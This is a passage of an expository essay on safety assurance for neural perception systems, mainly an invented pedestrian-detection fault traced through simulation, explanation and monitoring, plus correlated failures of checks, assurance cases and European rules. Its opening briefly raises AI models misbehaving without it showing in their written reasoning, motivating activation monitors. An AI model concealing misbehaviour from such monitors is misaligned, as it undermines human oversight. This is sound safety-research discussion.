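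OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models that don't rely only on their written reasoning. A company statement in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) mentions monitoring activations as one possibility. A probe that reads activations doesn't depend on what the model writes, but to measure how many cases of misbehavior it misses, developers need cases they have confirmed by some other means.

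## Combining simulation, explanation and instrumentation in an assurance case

Simulators can supply confirmed cases, because the engineers who put a pedestrian into a scene know that the pedestrian is there. They can use these cases to count how many failures a monitor misses. But a simulated failure doesn't show what in the network caused it, or how often the same failure happens on real roads. Explanation methods can suggest a cause, though usually several fit. Instrumentation can count how often the suspected cause appears in traffic, once engineers have decided what to look for.

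### One fault followed from the simulator to the road

The example in this part, including its numbers, is invented. A carmaker has a network that detects pedestrians in camera images. Its engineers run 2,000 simulations of a person crossing the street and count the runs in which the car brakes too late.

| | On a zebra crossing | Away from a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 1 of 500 | 2 of 500 |
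| Dusk | 4 of 500 | 56 of 500 |

To look for a cause, an engineer draws saliency maps for the successful runs at dusk. The maps colour the white stripes of the crossing as strongly as the person. The network may have learned to treat stripes as a sign of a pedestrian, which could easily happen if most people in its training photographs were on crossings. If so, the person's outline would be enough for detection in good light, but at dusk the network would also need the stripes.

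Better lighting could explain the table equally well, because street lamps in this simulator stand beside the crossings. Running the same scenarios again would not separate the two causes, since the stripes and the lamps always appear together. The engineers therefore take 200 dusk pictures in which the network found the person on a crossing, and change one thing at a time.

| Change to the picture | People missed, out of 200 |
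|---|---|
| Stripes erased, lamp left on | 58 |
| Lamp switched off, stripes kept | 11 |
| An equally large patch of road altered elsewhere | 3 |

The stripes affect the output much more than the lamp does. The engineers repeat the test on real photographs and get a similar result. This is good evidence that the output depends on the stripes, and gathering it requires no knowledge of any node.

Building the monitor requires knowing which nodes signal the crossing's stripes. Patching one group of nodes with activations from the same street without stripes makes the network miss 51 of the 200 people. Patching the same group with activations from other striped crossings makes it miss only 4. The group therefore signals stripes, rather than just supplying a steady input that the network needs.

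The engineers have the monitor check for the conditions of the fault, since detecting missed pedestrians directly would take a better detector. If it is dusk by the clock, the stripe nodes are off and the radar detects an object near the kerb, the car slows down and stores its pictures. Without the radar condition, the car would slow down on almost every street after sunset.

The cars also store a random sample of encounters that raised no alarm. After three months, reviewers find 26 late detections among the alarms and three more among 2,000 sampled encounters, all three in dark railway underpasses in the daytime. Scaling that rate to the fleet's roughly 100,000 encounters without an alarm gives an estimate of about 150 late detections that the monitor missed. With only three cases, the true number could plausibly be from 30 to 440, but even 30 is more than the 26 the monitor caught.

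The engineers add underpasses to the simulator, and the monitor now measures brightness in the picture instead of reading the clock. In the records, people also cross away from zebra crossings twice as often as the engineers assumed in the scenario list, so they double this scenario's weight in the estimated failure rate. If the engineers then retrain the network, they have to find the stripe nodes again but can reuse the test with edited pictures unchanged.

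The loop has dealt with one fault, which happened to appear in the simulator. The sample cannot include pedestrians whom neither the network nor the radar ever detected, because the car has no record of encountering them.

### Three checks and the faults they share

The engineers assumed that poor light means evening, so they overlooked underpasses in both the simulator and the monitor. A shared assumption like this can remove most of the benefit of adding another check.

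Suppose that three checks each miss 10% of faults. If they miss faults independently, all three miss only 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.1% of them. If they all miss the same faults, they jointly miss 10%, and the second and third checks add nothing. To see what happens in between, let c be the share of all faults that no check can find, and suppose the checks miss the remaining faults independently:

```
q             = (0.1 - c) / (1 - c)     share of the remaining faults

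that each check misses
missed by all = c + (1 - c) · q³
```

| Faults hidden from every check (c) | Faults that all three miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

If only 1% of faults are hidden from every check, the joint miss rate is about eleven times as high as independence predicts. Each check misses 10% of faults in all four rows, so an assessor who sees only the separate miss rates can't tell which row applies. The joint miss rate can also be lower than independence predicts, and it falls to zero if every fault that one check misses is caught by another. A carmaker therefore gains most from a check that catches faults the others miss, even if its own miss rate is mediocre.

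Common data is a likely cause of shared misses. If the simulated streets, the test photographs and the probe's examples all come from recordings in the same three cities, they may all lack underpasses. Shared labels are another likely cause. If the people who label photographs overlook somebody in a dark coat, a test will count the network's miss as a correct answer, and a probe trained on the same labels will learn to ignore such cases. A monitor that uses the network's own camera also loses its view when dirt covers the lens.

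Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that some situations are inherently hard, so different systems fail in them together. In their example, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the victim under a driverless Cruise car, which dragged the victim several yards. Probably nobody's training data included such a scene. Hard cases also don't seem to become rarer as developers collect more of them.

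They accept that groups of different perception systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they reject multiplying the systems' failure probabilities. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 trials would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but by the 3/p rule, checking this would take 300 million trials without a joint failure. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, also warn against assuming independence, but recommend estimating the correlation from experiments where possible.

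Whether such an experiment is possible depends on how rare the failures are. If three checks each miss 10% of faults, a carmaker could plant 1,000 faults and count how many all three miss. If the checks fail independently, the expected count is one. If the count is ten or more, the checks almost certainly tend to miss the same faults. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault planted.

Dependence can also ruin a calculation about a single network. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studies a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A network looks for the sign in 12 successive images, and the system confirms it if at least six images give a detection. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Pai concludes that the network may miss the sign in 10% of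 images. If the images were independent, the chance of missing it in seven or more of them would be

```
sum for k = 7 to 12 of  C(12, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(12 - k)  ≈  0.5 in 10,000
```

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 12 images. That is comfortably within the limit. But if the network either finds the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. The network misses 10% of images in both cases.

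Pai recognises that successive images are not independent, and assumes independence only to set the requirements, which engineers would then have to verify with real image sequences. The distinction is sound, but a test report could easily obscure it by stating only that the network detected the sign in 90% of images. As with pedestrians, an assessor should count encounters rather than images.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

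An assurance case makes such gaps easier to see, because somebody has to write down how each piece of evidence supports the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a hierarchy in which the top claim rests on more specific subclaims, the lowest subclaims rest on evidence, and an argument justifies each step. The invented carmaker might claim that its retrained car brakes in time for at least 99% of pedestrians who cross away from a zebra crossing in poor light.

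| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated scenarios resemble those on real streets | Three months of fleet records | The records lack people whom no sensor detected |
| The car brakes in time in at least 99% of simulated runs | 300 varied runs without a late stop | The simulator may make poor light look too bright |
| The simulator agrees with reality | 60 runs repeated on a test track with the same results | 60 runs cannot rule out a disagreement in up to 5% of cases |
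| The network no longer relies on stripes | The test with edited pictures, repeated on the new version | Another part of the background may have replaced the stripes |

The argument is that results from realistic scenarios in an accurate simulator carry over to the road. The last subclaim adds a reason to expect similar results on streets that differ slightly from the simulated ones. The evidence does not support the claim of 99%, because the simulated failure rate could be up to 1% and the simulator could be wrong in up to another 5% of cases. It supports a figure of about 94%. The carmaker can lower the claim or run more tests. If it ran 600 simulated runs and repeated all of them on the track, with no failures and no disagreements between simulator and track, each of the two rates would be below 0.5% and the claim of 99% would stand. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so the confidence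 in both together is somewhat lower.

In safety engineering, a defeater is a doubt that could overturn a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want cases to be indefeasible, meaning that no realistic new information would change the conclusion, and they want someone to argue against each case before anyone relies on it. The last row of the table is weak by this standard. The engineers tested for stripes because a saliency map highlighted them, and they have no complete list of the other background features the network might use.

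In Bloomfield and Rushby's account of conventional assurance, engineers have to show that anything in the system that does not come from a requirement, such as the unused part of a program library, does no unacceptable harm. The reliance on stripes doesn't come from a requirement either, but this row is so difficult because an engineer can't find that reliance by looking for code that can't be traced to a requirement.

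Evidence from explanations needs its own argument. In 2020, Ward and Habli, of the University of York, published a reusable pattern for arguing that developers use the right method and format of explanation for the right time, setting and audience. A patching experiment suits an engineer diagnosing a fault over several weeks. A driver with half a second to react needs a warning, and an accident investigator needs stored pictures and the exact version of the network. The carmaker's saliency map was suitable for suggesting what to test, but it would have been poor final evidence for an assessor because it fitted two different causes.

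In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a broader method that sorts the claims, arguments and evidence in a case into types and provides templates for combining them. The five types of argument are demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based and normative. The evidence can come from experiments, internal mechanisms, comparisons, experts, formal proofs, models or field use. The carmaker's case combines a risk-based argument about late braking with a causal argument about stripes.

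Sorting the evidence can reveal that a case has, for example, none from the field. It doesn't show how much weight each piece deserves or whether two pieces share a weakness, and Lee and colleagues allow the types to overlap. They tried the method on a government system that evaluates tenders, so its value for a car or an aircraft is untested. They include mechanisms in their list of evidence, but they also say that nobody can interpret the internal mechanisms of large networks causally. Mechanisms can still support a claim if it is narrow enough. The carmaker, for example, showed that some decisions depend on stripes without understanding the rest of the network.

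They are especially useful for systems that have no correct answers to test against. Developers of these systems often argue that the new system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, although nobody certified those. Lee and colleagues also point out that many products rely on another company's language model, which that company may change without notice. The product's assurance case can then become outdated even though the product's owner has changed nothing.

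The context of a claim deserves as much attention as its evidence. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that takes instructions in ordinary language. They list situations such as overtaking or reversing, and argue for each that the system rejects dangerous instructions and follows safe ones. The second part is necessary because a system that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first. The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use, but one stated context is that it runs in the CARLA driving simulator. A reader who overlooked that line could mistake the case for evidence about real roads.

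### Guarding the network or assuring it

The carmaker spent most of its effort on the network. Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the network as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems that engineers can assure in the conventional way.

Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that a system that has run for n hours without a failure has about an even chance of running for another n hours without one, if nothing else is known about it. Conventional assurance raises this estimate by giving engineers reasons to believe that the system has no dangerous faults. A system without faults never fails, so if engineers are 95% sure that it has none, it has at least a 95% chance of surviving any period of use, even before testing. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that n hours of testing can then justify confidence in about 10n more. An aircraft system that has to work for 100,000 hours in its first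 year would need 10,000 hours of tests, and experience from each year would support confidence in the next.

They doubt that a neural network qualifies for this shortcut, since nobody understands one well enough to be 95% sure that it has no dangerous faults. The stripes example supports their doubt. The carmaker found and removed a cause, but that gives little evidence of how many other faults remain.

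Guards work well when a simple measurement is enough to detect danger. An unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can bring it back, whatever the network does. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

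A car among pedestrians is much harder to guard. The guard, software that checks the network's steering and braking, needs the positions of the people nearby and usually gets them from the network itself. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the guard will allow a path through that person. The guard could have its own learned perception system, but somebody would have to assure that system too, and when their outputs conflict, the guard's may be wrong.

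Combining the outputs of several perception systems can add faults. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the changing labels in the Tempe crash partly to software that gave priority first to one sensor and then to another. Their list of the labels only weakly supports this, because every label after the first came from the lidar.

They are more hopeful about a design that predicts what the sensors should report next and investigates any mismatch. If a vehicle ahead vanishes from view, the system might infer that another vehicle is hiding it, and move over. But they concede that such a system can confirm its own mistakes. If it cannot detect white lorries against clouds, it will leave them out of both its model of the road and its predictions, so the sensor data will match what it predicted.

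The remaining option is a guard without machine learning, such as a radar that triggers the brakes. Engineers can assure such a guard, but it is crude. The main network might recognise an empty cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the guard detects only an obstacle and brakes hard. The guard also covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Nor does a collision guard stop driverless taxis from getting in the way of fire engines, and San Francisco has reported dozens of such cases.

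Bloomfield and Rushby propose arranging the systems in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the plant, a second system keeps it within safe limits, and a third, which engineers assure to the highest level, shuts it down. In a car, the main network would drive, a different network would watch for danger, and a conventional emergency system would brake if both failed. The two networks only have to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. If they share more blind spots than expected, the car brakes hard more often, but the emergency system still prevents the accident.

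That holds only for accidents the emergency system can detect and prevent. To cover more accidents, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several such systems, each for a narrow set of conditions. One for dense traffic would use radar and braking, while one for motorways would look further ahead and control speed. Another component would have to recognise the conditions and choose the right system, and engineers would have to assure that component as well. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to be fairly simple, but they do not show that a set of such systems would cover a city street.

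Other engineers try to assure the network itself. Pai's method does this by turning a limit for the whole aircraft into a requirement for a single network. The "learning assurance" that European aviation authorities are developing does it by controlling how a team collects data, trains the network and tests it. Assuring the network is useful because a good network detects danger earlier than a simple guard, which leaves time to slow down gently, and is the only protection against dangers the guard can't detect.

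Bloomfield and Rushby welcome such work as good practice but do not consider it enough for critical systems. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues reached a similar view in 2020. They recommended monitors that reduce the trust placed in machine learning, and suspected that it may never be possible to verify some vision networks for the properties that matter in traffic.

On the evidence so far, Bloomfield and Rushby are right that engineers do not understand large networks well enough to rely on them alone. Their alternative is convincing for the aircraft in its block of airspace, but for the car it depends on an emergency system that reliably detects pedestrians without machine learning, and they don't show that one exists. Until one does, a carmaker needs both a guard and the best available evidence about the network, and should state which dangers only the network covers.

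### What European rules ask for

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in writing down what evidence about a network should contain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean developed a "W-shaped" process, which Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. The W adds a second V for data and training:

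1. Write the requirements for the network and derive the requirements for its data from them.
2. Collect and label separate data for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose the candidate designs and the measures of success, then train.
4. Evaluate the trained network on the test data and study its failures.
5. Transfer the network to the aircraft's computer, and check that it is still accurate and fast enough there.
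6. Have the data and the training checked independently against the requirements.

The fifth step is easy to overlook, but engineers often simplify a network to fit a small computer, and results from the original do not automatically apply to the version that flies. The report, which is not binding, also covers explainability, runtime monitors and the detection of inputs unlike the training data, so following it would require most of the kinds of evidence in the carmaker's loop.

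EASA is preparing binding rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also extended its guidance to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) still lists that version as a proposed issue.

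Industry is writing a more detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes it as guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. The two standards bodies invited comments on a draft in August 2025 and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE calls it a process standard, so developers would show compliance largely through records of how they built and checked a system. EUROCAE also plans to publish a report in June 2027 on reinforcement learning and the gaps in the standard.

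The EU AI Act covers many more industries. Its Annex IV lists the technical documentation that the provider of a high-risk system must prepare before selling it:

- the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them
- the origin of the training data and how people selected, labelled and cleaned it
- the test methods and measures, with dated and signed reports
- the expected accuracy, the known limits and the foreseeable risks
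- the arrangements for human oversight and a plan for monitoring the system after sale

These items include test results, an account of the system's general logic, and monitoring in use, but Annex IV does not prescribe a method for any of them. The account of general logic is the least certain because, as Mahale found, different defensible analyses of the same network can lead to contradictory accounts of how it works.

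The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

A network that ranks job applicants falls under Annex IV directly. Networks in cars and aircraft mostly do not, because the Act leaves them to the rules of their own industries, which must take its requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as aviation's response to those requirements. The maker of a pedestrian detector would therefore meet the Act's requirements mainly through vehicle regulations, including any future ones that adopt them.
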